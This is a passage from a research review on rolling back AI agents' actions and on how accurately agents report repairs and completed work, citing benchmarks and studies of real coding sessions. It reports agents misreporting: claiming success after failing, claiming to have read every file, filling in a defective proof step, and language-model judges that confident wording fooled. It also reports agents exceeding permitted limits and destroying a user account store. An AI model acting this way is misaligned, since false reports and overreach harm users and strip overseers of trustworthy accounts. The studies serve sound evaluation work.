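Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. He agreed with the registry on 75, chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6. The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class for tools whose actions can be undone exactly. Of the 31 tools that the registry placed in R1, he kept one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. This is partly because the registry's ratings leave out side effects such as automatic notifications. If an edit to a shared document also alerts other people, the rating covers only the edit, while a reviewer may reasonably count the alert as irreversible.

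The review is weak evidence about which ratings are right, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the 148 ratings, he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. It is better evidence that for many tools it isn't obvious whether an action can be undone, even to people who wrote the definitions.

An owner who can't rely on undo can instead approve an agent's risky actions in advance. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would interrupt people by applying their rules to recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, doing simulated jobs in areas such as banking, retail and air travel. In 1,209 runs without any attack, the rules would have paused the agent at 1,904 of 8,761 actions, more than one in five. A simpler rule that requires approval for any action that changes something would have paused it 1,895 times, so their more detailed rules didn't reduce interruptions.

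Of the 29 successful recorded attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could trace to a particular action, their rules would have paused all 29, and the simpler rule would have paused 18. The whole difference arose because their rules treat visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. Since these were recordings, nobody knows how users would have answered the requests for approval.

All the recovery tests used small artificial examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to check particular claims about recovery, not to represent everyday use. The later edits also came strictly after the agent's, so the tests don't show what happens if someone is typing while the restore runs. They show that these losses can happen, but not how often they happen in daily use. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act alone.

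### Restoring the agent and not its customers

An operator can also roll back the agent itself. Some companies now let software rewrite an agent's instructions based on records of its mistakes, and if a rewrite makes things worse, the operator wants the old agent back. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested this kind of rollback on a simulated airline help desk, where an agent handles bookings for customers played by another language model.

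The agent and the simulated customers behave a little differently each time, so Wang and Qi first compared the unchanged agent with itself. It got the same result, pass or fail, on 95% of 20 test tasks. They then changed its instructions, restored the old ones from a saved copy, and compared again. The figure was again 95%, as expected, since the restored instructions were identical to the originals. This result gives a baseline for judging other kinds of undo.

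One experiment tested an undo without a saved copy. Wang and Qi hid the old instructions and had a language model write new ones to reverse the change. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 tasks, against 98% when they compared the original with itself. The automatic check that changes must pass before going live rejected all three, so none took effect. The attempts were also close rewrites of one another, which makes them more like one test than three. Still, the result is a reason for caution when an agent offers to restore something from memory.

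Wang and Qi also measured what the changed instructions had done while in force. They ran three altered agents on 50 tasks each, and 38 of the 150 results differed from the original agent's. After subtracting the variation that occurs anyway, they found that the changes had altered about 17% of outcomes. Restoring the original instructions exactly doesn't reverse any of these outcomes, such as the refusal of a customer's valid request.

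Of the 38 changed results, 20 went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate hardly moved. An operator who watched only that rate could wrongly conclude that the change had done nothing and that reversing it had left nothing to repair.

Wang and Qi list four things that an operator might change and then restore: the agent's instructions, its tool definitions, its stored skills and the underlying model. They judge that restoring any of them leaves the effects on users in place. They tested only changes to instructions, so their judgments about the other three rest on reasoning. They also note that their 17% figure leaves out real side effects such as refunds, which someone would have to track where the agent's tools act on outside systems.

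### Leftovers inside the agent

A rollback can also miss parts of the agent's own state. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes three places where traces of an abandoned attempt can survive. The full session transcript may still contain the removed exchanges, and the agent may reload them later. Notes that the agent saved for future sessions may remain. The server that runs the language model may also keep a *cache*, a stored result of processing the conversation so far, which it reuses to avoid reprocessing everything for each reply.

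Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of leftover caches in seven families of open-weight models. In 25 of 63 cases, the cache from an abandoned attempt changed a decision it should not have affected, even though the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The problem arises only if the server keeps its cache when the agent abandons an attempt, so Shah and Kathrotia don't expect it in every product.

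The shop's agent may have saved a note that three customers overpaid. If the owner rewinds the conversation but doesn't delete the note, the agent could read it the next day and propose the refunds again. The owner can't easily notice this, because the restored conversation doesn't contain the note. Leftover cached data is even harder to find, and a shop that uses another company's model usually can't inspect that company's servers.

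Shah and Kathrotia planted faults, including rollbacks that left the server's cache in place, in 120 simulated runs. A log of tool calls alone was enough to detect 16.7% of the faults. A fuller record, which also covered what moved between the conversation, the saved notes and the server, was enough to detect 98.3%. They designed both the faults and the record, so the second figure is probably higher than an operator would see in practice. The comparison still suggests that an ordinary action log is a poor basis for saying that a rollback was complete.

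### Actions that happen twice

An agent may repeat a payment if a rollback has erased its record of the first one. Banks guard against repeats by ignoring any request whose unique reference they have already seen, much as Gray's list of delayed actions does.

Zheng and colleagues found that checking for repeated references fails to prevent duplicate payments after an agent is restored. An ordinary program retries a request with the same reference, but a restored agent writes the request again and may invent a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment. They ran Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, against simulated services, including a bank that checked for repeated references. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate action, compared with none of the 10 trials without one.

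The checkpoint always came just before the action, which made the agent likely to repeat it. Ten trials with one model also can't establish how often this happens in real products. The trials do show that a bank's duplicate check is not enough. In the shop, a second round of refunds would raise the owner's loss from $120 to $240. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of irreversible actions that a rollback doesn't erase, and checking every new request against it. They had not yet built or tested this defence.

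### The case for rollback

Rollback still helps agents finish more of their work when software can restore nearly everything that matters. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a tool for returning to an earlier point in its task. The tool restores the files and the conversation together, but keeps a note that the agent writes beforehand about what went wrong and what to try instead.

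Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 long engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could rewind. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it completed 33.7% and 51.2%. They also restarted 50 failed runs from their points of failure. Agents that could rewind rescued 30% of these runs, against 8% for agents that could not, so most still failed either way.

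One task shows where rewind's advantage comes from. The agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It repaired the library, then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent without rewind tried to recreate them. Its versions were broken in the right way but didn't match the originals, so it failed the task. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. The agent with rewind returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs and completed the task.

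An agent with an incomplete rewind can do worse than one with no rewind. Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of the rewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on the same 82 tasks. With two of the three reduced versions, the agent completed fewer tasks than an agent that could not rewind.

| What the rewind did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restored files and conversation, kept the note | 87.8% |
| Restored files, left the conversation as it was | 65.9% |
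| No rewind available | 62.2% |
| Restored files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restored the conversation, left the files as they were | 43.9% |

The bottom row resembles the choice that Claude Code calls "Restore conversation". The agent returns to an earlier understanding of the project, while the files keep the changes it has made since. Users may have a good reason to pick this option, such as keeping useful edits, but the result suggests that it would help to tell the agent what has changed.

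Two features of the benchmark favour rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues chose tasks that involve operations ordinary tools can't reverse, such as dropping a database column. After each failed submission, a checking program also told the agent which requirement it had missed, whereas the shop's owner could tell it only after finding the damage herself. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about 4 more tasks out of 89.

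Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, pursue a similar idea, but a separate reviewing step decides when to go back and how far. Their method also separates lessons that remain true after a rollback, such as how a tool behaves, from claims about the current state, which the rollback may have made false. They tested it with three language models on simulated household chores, simulated science experiments and research questions that require web searches and other tools. Its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method, depending on the model. In one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, a method that reflects on its mistakes without restoring anything did better, by 2 points.

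Rollback alone added little. On the science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3, an agent with no recovery method succeeded 67.9% of the time, one that could roll back but kept no lessons succeeded 69.4%, and one that did both succeeded 76.8%. Rolling back can also discard good work if the agent does it at the wrong time or goes back too far. With the same model, an earlier rollback method, GA-Rollback, averaged 47.7% across the three benchmarks, against 62.9% with no recovery method.

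Both groups measured whether the agent eventually finished its task, and both used environments that software can reset. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace, but Zhuang and colleagues note that it does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. It can also miss changes inside the workspace. If the workspace is a Git project, for example, a rewind restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the history. The test tasks had no customers and no colleagues editing the same files, so they could not produce the losses that Waghmare and Sufi found. Both studies are preprints, like most studies of agent rollback, and the reported gains come from the researchers who designed the methods.

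The shop's owner could still get much of this benefit by having the agent work on a copy of the files and database, with refunds and emails held in an outbox. The agent could then rewind as often as needed without affecting customers or colleagues' work. The owner would still have to merge the finished copy into the live shop, where new orders would have arrived in the meantime.

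## Benchmark tests of agents that report success or repair

After a repair, an agent normally reports that the problem is fixed, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. The experiments on undo commands compared files and databases before and after a restore and included little analysis of these reports. Other researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that compare an agent's report with what happened. The benchmark that comes closest to testing claims of recovery gives agents a broken online service to repair.

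### Repairing a running service

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built the 20 tasks in *Incident-Arena* on three working applications: a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, the online-shop software Saleor and the business software Frappe. In each task they ran simulated traffic through the application and planted one to three faults, such as a service with too few database connections for its traffic. The agent had an hour and limited permissions, and could declare the job complete at any time. Ten combinations of model and agent software tried each task three times at every available reasoning setting, making 3,000 runs in total.

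After the agent stopped, a program measured the service's speed, errors and completed requests for three minutes under fresh traffic. It also restarted the affected service or repeated the fault's trigger to test whether the repair would last, and checked that the agent had changed only what it was allowed to change. A run passed only if it met every condition. Fu and colleagues confirmed for each task that a scripted correct fix passed and that doing nothing failed. They say some earlier benchmarks have much looser criteria, with AIOpsLab accepting a repair if every service is up afterwards and ITBench accepting one if the alert clears.

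OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The other eight models passed between 26% and 44%.

Because Fu and colleagues knew the correct actions for each task, they could distinguish agents that missed the fault from agents that fixed it but still failed. The agent carried out the whole reference fix in 1,638 runs, but only 966 (59%) passed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered when the program measured it. Sometimes a queue was still emptying or a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had already done damage that the agent had not cleaned up, such as duplicating records.

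Another 329 runs failed a safety check. In 38 of them, the agent had corrected the number of database connections and then raised it past the permitted limit.

It would seem to follow that agents should wait longer before declaring success. The timing data do not support that simple advice.

| After the agent had made the whole fix | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
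| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |
| Changed nothing further | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |

Agents that declared early also did better on 11 of the 12 tasks where Fu and colleagues could compare early and late declarations, so harder tasks don't explain the pattern. Agents that take longer may already be struggling, so the figures don't prove that taking longer causes failure. But many agents used the extra time to change more things, and those that made nine or more read-only checks passed less often than those that made fewer. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test the service under load and otherwise leave the fix alone.

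Agents were much worse at noticing that they had fixed only part of a problem. Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. Agents made part of the reference fix in 595 runs on these tasks, and only 15 of those runs passed. Agents still declared 549 of the 595 complete, so at least 534 of those declarations were wrong by the benchmark's standard. An agent that repairs one of two faults may well see the service improve and conclude that the repair succeeded.

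One of the benchmark's tables lists 1,139 passes in 3,000 runs, but the counts of full and incomplete fixes add up to 1,039 passes in 2,967 runs, and the 33 missing runs can't account for the difference. Thirteen of the 20 tasks use the chat system. More importantly for rollback, the agents were repairing faults that researchers had planted, and an agent might describe its own mistakes differently. The benchmark scores the agent's declaration that the job is finished, but not the wording of its explanation.

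### What one successful check supports

In a side experiment, Fu and colleagues made one of the Frappe repairs impossible. A program that the agent couldn't reach put the database fault back about once a second, so any fix lasted only a moment. The agent had to state whether it had resolved the fault. The researchers ran one combination of model and software 17 times each on this version and the normal one.

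On the normal version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly all 17 times. On the impossible version, it reported the fault resolved 11 times and unresolved 6 times. Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent had written a test record to the database, and the write had succeeded because the fault had not yet returned.

Suppose the program restores the fault on every full second. The agent removes the fault at 10.3 seconds and successfully writes a test record at 10.6. The fault returns at 11.0. At 15.0 the agent reports that the problem is resolved, based on a test result that has been out of date for four seconds.

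The successful write shows that the database accepted writes at 10.6 seconds, but "resolved" implies that it would keep accepting them for hours afterward. To justify that claim, the agent has to keep testing for longer than the fault takes to return. In this case, a write every second for ten seconds would have been enough.

Some faults return only when an event such as a restart triggers them. If a bad setting comes back whenever the service restarts, the agent can test for a whole day without seeing it unless it restarts the service. This problem was common in the main experiment, where 782 failed runs involved a change that was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.

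A restore can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop's agent had left a program running that rewrites one of the 6 edited files every hour. The restore button would put the old contents back, and the success message would be accurate when it appeared. The owner could open the file and see that it was correct. But the checkpoint did not cover the running program, which would overwrite the file again within an hour.

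Fu and colleagues present the 11 false reports as evidence that their checks can catch a false report, not as a measure of how agents behave. This interpretation is right because the reports come from one deliberately impossible task. They still show how an agent can draw a false conclusion from a genuine test result.

### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success after failing. It used published recordings from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by another language model. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the state of the system with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The recordings covered 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of the runs failed.

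Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. He counted a false success if the message used phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and did not admit any difficulty. He counted an honest failure if the agent said it couldn't do the job or passed the customer to a human. He found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 cases that fitted neither description clearly.

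| Type of customer service | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | About 6% |

Advani reports the shares of failed runs, and the last column is calculated from his counts. The 45% and 47% mean that when an airline or retail agent failed, it claimed success nearly half the time. They could easily be misquoted as the share of all conversations that end in a false claim.

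If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. That would be a high error rate for refunds, and a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" can't tell whether the message is true.

The telecom figure may be so low because the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, whereas in the other two domains only the agent could act on the system. A customer who can see that their phone still doesn't work is likely to say so before the agent ends the conversation. Advani offers this only as a possibility, because there is just one such domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

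Even if the explanation is right, the shop couldn't rely on it much. Customers waiting for money have a reason to complain when it doesn't arrive, but the three who received $40 by mistake don't, and would probably not report that the agent's reversal had failed.

Advani had a person label 200 of the failures to check his sorting, and the labels matched it in 91.5% of cases. The method doesn't test each claim separately. A run fails if any part of the final state is wrong, so an agent might truthfully report a refund but fail because it also changed the wrong address. Some of the 616 messages may therefore be accurate about the action they mention but misleading about the whole job, which is still a serious fault in a report used to decide whether an incident is over.

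The rates varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database field. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The problem therefore does not result from how he read the agents' messages, but GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, the models tested, are older ones from 2023 and 2024. He also had to exclude two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

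### Why language models missed the false reports

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent completed its task. Advani tested five models as judges on 295 of the tau2-bench runs, and none did well.

He scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.640. No judge scored higher even when told exactly what the task required, which the agent had not been told.

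Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident language as evidence of completion. Three judges whose scores he compared in detail rated transcripts with words such as "successfully" as much more complete, regardless of the actual outcome. They were also more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success, so a company that relied on such a judge would mostly catch agents that had already reported their own failure.

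Confident wording misleads judges, but it can't be the whole explanation. They also seem to have trouble working out from a list of tool results whether the job was done. When Advani removed the agent's last message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.576 to 0.640. But when he removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool results, the best judge reached only 0.605. All five judges are older models, so current ones may do better.

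A much simpler program, trained on word and phrase frequencies, did better than the judges. If reviewers had read only the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, they would have found 72% of the false successes, against 13% with the best judge. Half of the runs they read would have been fine. The program had also learned the vocabulary of its subject, so it was much less reliable when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round. He recommends using it to choose which runs to review, and comparing the agent's account directly with the system when more is at stake.

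Judges can miss a false report even when the record contradicts it. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of 596 agent records, most of which the researchers had generated and then altered to contain errors. In one record, the agent tries to email a meeting agenda, and the mail tool returns a message that the server is unavailable. The agent then tells the user that the email "has been sent successfully to all participants".

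The benchmark puts false reports in the same class as repeating a finished action or carrying on after an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found and correctly classified 47.4% of the errors in this class, and GPT-5.5 24.1%. Across all the classes, three people trained on the same definitions scored about 81%, compared with about 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers inserted most of the errors themselves, so these figures measure how well auditors find and classify errors, not how often agents make false reports.

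Fu and colleagues avoided the problem by grading repairs without a language model. In the shop, a program could count the refunds in the payment company's ledger, and the confidence of the agent's report would not affect the count.

### Claims to have read every file

A recovery claim often includes a statement about the agent's own work, such as "I checked all the restored files." *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) tested such statements from 12 models on five jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each job required an agent to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. The files for each job fitted within the amount of text that each of the main models could handle at once, and the researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents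 to lie.

They recorded everything the agents' tools returned and counted a file as read if that output included even one line unique to the file. This rule is generous, since opening the first page of a long document is enough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified each report. The task was much easier than the one Advani gave his judges, because the model received the list of unread files and only had to decide whether the agent had claimed to have read them.

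Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of run misleading. These two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and about 55% of all runs.

| Model | Runs | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
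|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 95% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65% |
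| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has fewer runs because it refused the three jobs that involved reviewing code. People could disagree about whether silence about a gap is misleading, but the prompts had asked the agents to explain how they chose what to review. The fourth column counts only explicit claims, and there Grok 4.6 looks much better but the Claude models do not.

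Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone should check again.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to share the work with helper agents or forbade it. With helpers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to about 183, because many more reviews were complete. This is one reason to give both the number and the share.

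The researchers made the jobs large and demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for a short task such as looking at 6 restored files. Rates from real coding sessions would be a better guide to everyday use. The researchers also developed the jobs mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results for Anthropic's models worse.

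### Mistaken and knowing misreports

An agent may give a false report because it is mistaken or because it knowingly misreports. Better ways to check its work may help a mistaken agent, but an agent that knowingly misreports could also give a false account of those checks.

These benchmarks are good at showing that a report was false but much weaker at showing why. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) explains that a record of the agent's actions establishes what happened, but not necessarily what the agent judged to be true when it wrote the report.

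The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from the impossible repair in *Incident-Arena*, where each of the 11 false reports followed a real test that had passed. The agent therefore had some grounds for its conclusion, though not enough. Advani's recordings are less clear. The state of the database contradicts the agent's messages, but he did not establish for each message whether the agent had seen evidence of this. He found that, in the reasoning it wrote before its false claims, Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking. That suggests a careless mistake, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

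Smyth and colleagues come closer to showing that an agent could have known its claim was false. An agent's own transcript records every file it opened, so the information needed to correct the claim "I read all 240 files" was available to it. This still doesn't show that the agent used that information and chose to contradict it. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that identifying it requires no judgment about intent.

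In one of their smaller tests, they gave a model a single mathematical proof with a defective step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the step in its correct form, apparently because it recognized a familiar argument and filled in what should have been there. It also claimed that every step came with a justification, though the defective step had none. An agent that looks at a restored file and describes the version it expects would make the same error, and rereading the file might not correct it.

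Training may also contribute. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the people or programs that grade a model during training will reward a convincing summary if they don't see the work itself. A report that admits a gap could then score worse than one that hides it. They did not test this, and a model trained this way might produce false reports without knowing, in any meaningful sense, that they are false.

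### Testing the sentence "I reverted it"

None of these benchmarks has an agent undo its own change and then scores the statement "I reverted it". The agents in *Incident-Arena* repaired other people's faults, those in tau2-bench served customers, and Smyth and colleagues tested claims about reading. Waghmare and Sufi, and Wang and Qi, tested the undo itself but not the agent's report of it. *UndoBench* (2026) measures an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do the original job. Its main comparison includes methods such as retrying a request under the same reference but omits restoring a checkpoint, because a tester can't copy a remote payment service.

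The nearest evidence concerns reports of damage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined what agents told users at the end of 739 runs in which the agent had damaged a database. In 172 of them (23.3%), the agent gave no report, said that nothing had changed, or failed to name anything it had changed. In 123 of these 172 runs, there was no report, nearly always because the agent had used up its allowed number of turns. In 49 (8.0%) of the 616 reports that agents did write, they missed or denied the change.

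Before they began, the researchers decided to conclude that agents' reports misstate the damage only if the lower end of the estimated range was above 25%. It was 20.4%, so by that rule the result did not support the claim. An 8% rate is also far below the rates in the overclaiming study, which suggests that agents are more forthcoming about changes they have made than about work they have skipped. But the comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and scoring.

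An agent that runs out of turns halfway through a repair leaves the user with a damaged database and no report, so a user who looks only at the reports that arrive will miss these cases.

The scoring was also lenient, because a program accepted any report that named the changed object, such as a table, and nobody reread the reports it accepted. A report that said "I dropped the `orders` table by mistake and have restored it" would therefore pass even if the table were still missing. The program also rejected some accurate reports.

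## What real coding sessions show about agents' reports

Records of real coding sessions can show what agents get wrong in reports people relied on, and how much work it takes to correct the errors. In benchmarks, researchers invent the tasks and nobody depends on the results. Two large studies from 2026 use records of real sessions. The second study's examples of admitted errors come from the first, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

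### Reports that developers challenged

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Some developers used an agent in a code editor, and others used one in the terminal, usually Claude Code. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer then objected. A second pass discarded episodes that the log didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

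Agents inaccurately reported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Typically, the agent claimed that something was finished or working when it wasn't. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete. The agent answered that all 10 parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because a database column it needed did not exist.

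The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected to something, not of sessions or reports. Even if each of the 3,640 false reports came from a different session, they would cover only about 18% of sessions. The count also omits false reports that nobody noticed and those that a developer fixed without comment. The second pass removed about 4,900 more episodes of all kinds because the log might not have recorded what the agent did, and some of those may have been false reports.

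Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But developers objected less often per message over the same period, so the larger share doesn't mean they encountered more false reports. The rise was not statistically significant within editor or terminal sessions taken separately. Terminal episodes involve inaccurate self-reporting more often (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors), and terminal sessions became more common later in the period, which may explain part of the increase.

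### Damage that was hard to reverse

In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. The agent damaged something in 1,372 episodes, about 8.5% of the total. GPT-5.4 labeled where the damage was and whether a quick revert could undo it. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Tang and colleagues published.

| Where the damage was | Episodes | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The code the agent was working on | 1,040 | 1 |
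| Other project files and version history | 254 | 4 |
| Settings and environment | 29 | 1 |
| External systems | 49 | 5 |

Damage to code, which checkpoints are best at undoing, was almost always easy to reverse. Damage to external systems was hard to reverse in about 1 case in 10. This pattern fits the output commit problem, but the rates are rough because only 11 cases were hard to reverse and GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' on 64 of 100 test episodes.

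In one of the 11 cases, restoring the files did not repair the damage. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, so the agent changed the configuration of Cognito, Amazon's service for storing user accounts. According to the developer, the change replaced the store of accounts and destroyed existing users' data. The developer restored the old configuration code but had to recover the rest by hand. A later change by the agent would have deleted the store again.

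Only 9.33% of episodes reached a visible resolution in the logs, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in only about 45 episodes. Agents probably repaired many more problems than the logs show, since developers tend to report failures and move on without comment when a repair works.

### Checking reports that nobody had challenged

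In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues from Peking University and Microsoft looked for false or unsupported claims, including ones developers hadn't noticed. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of terminal sessions that also supplied 5,785 of the sessions in the first study. They took one report from each session that contained any, and kept the 435 that were clearly about the agent's own work.

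One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and another verified the judgments. They called a claim faithful if these records supported everything it covered, including the conditions and the software version it described. They called it unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if it clearly asserted more than the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They left a claim unresolved if the records couldn't settle it.

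In one session, an agent reported that installing a package had generated a file, but it never looked for the file afterward. The claim was accepted because the file had been absent before, and the installation succeeded and normally creates it. In another session, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." That line shows that the checker ran but not whether it found errors, and a later run found a formatting error. A claim can therefore be unfaithful because the agent had no basis for it, even if it might have turned out to be true.

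Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 33% to 42%. Of those 162 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. A reader who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to recheck the rest.

The 37.24% includes every report with at least one unfaithful claim, so the share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues published for their detector imply that 484 of 2,356 claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful.

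### What the agents got wrong

To study the kinds of error, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases, drawn from 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the episodes in which the developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which gave them 395 claims. For 339 of these, the records were good enough to establish exactly what was wrong.

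| Error | Claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) |
| – said the work was complete when a required part was missing or wrong | 110 |
| – promised behavior under a condition the code did not handle | 71 |
| – treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked | 56 |
| Misreported a number, an action or the result of a check | 45 (13.3%) |
| Gave an unsupported cause or a wrong technical rule | 42 (12.4%) |
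| Credited real work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 (8.3%) |

Some claims belong in more than one row.

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main copy of the project, and the pull request took its contents from a branch in a contributor's copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried a different branch name, which changed nothing, and then found that it had been pushing to the wrong copy. It pushed the same work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request now contained it.

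Everything the agent had done before writing "Done" was real, but the code had gone to the wrong place. More tests would not have exposed the mistake because the code was fine, so someone had to look at the pull request itself.

The admitted cases show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. A claim was included only if the developer noticed the problem and complained, the agent conceded, and the log held enough evidence to explain it. Developers notice a broken button much sooner than a wrong explanation of why it failed, so the 69.3% figure for overstated success may be too high.

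The random sample is a better guide to frequency because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. However, Yang and colleagues could judge only what the log recorded. An agent's claim about a live service stayed unresolved if nothing in the log could confirm or contradict it, and a report with no other problem counted among the 273 with no unfaithful claims. Abandoned sessions may also have left no log. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs and worked on public projects, so the rate could differ inside companies. Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

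Together, the two studies suggest that most unfaithful claims go unchallenged. More than a third of the single reports in the random sample had something wrong with them, but developers visibly objected to a report in at most 18% of sessions, even though a session can contain many reports. The studies cover different mixes of sessions, and some of the errors were probably too small to be worth a complaint.

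### What a correction takes

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the admitted cases from the report to the last step that dealt with the problem. This took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

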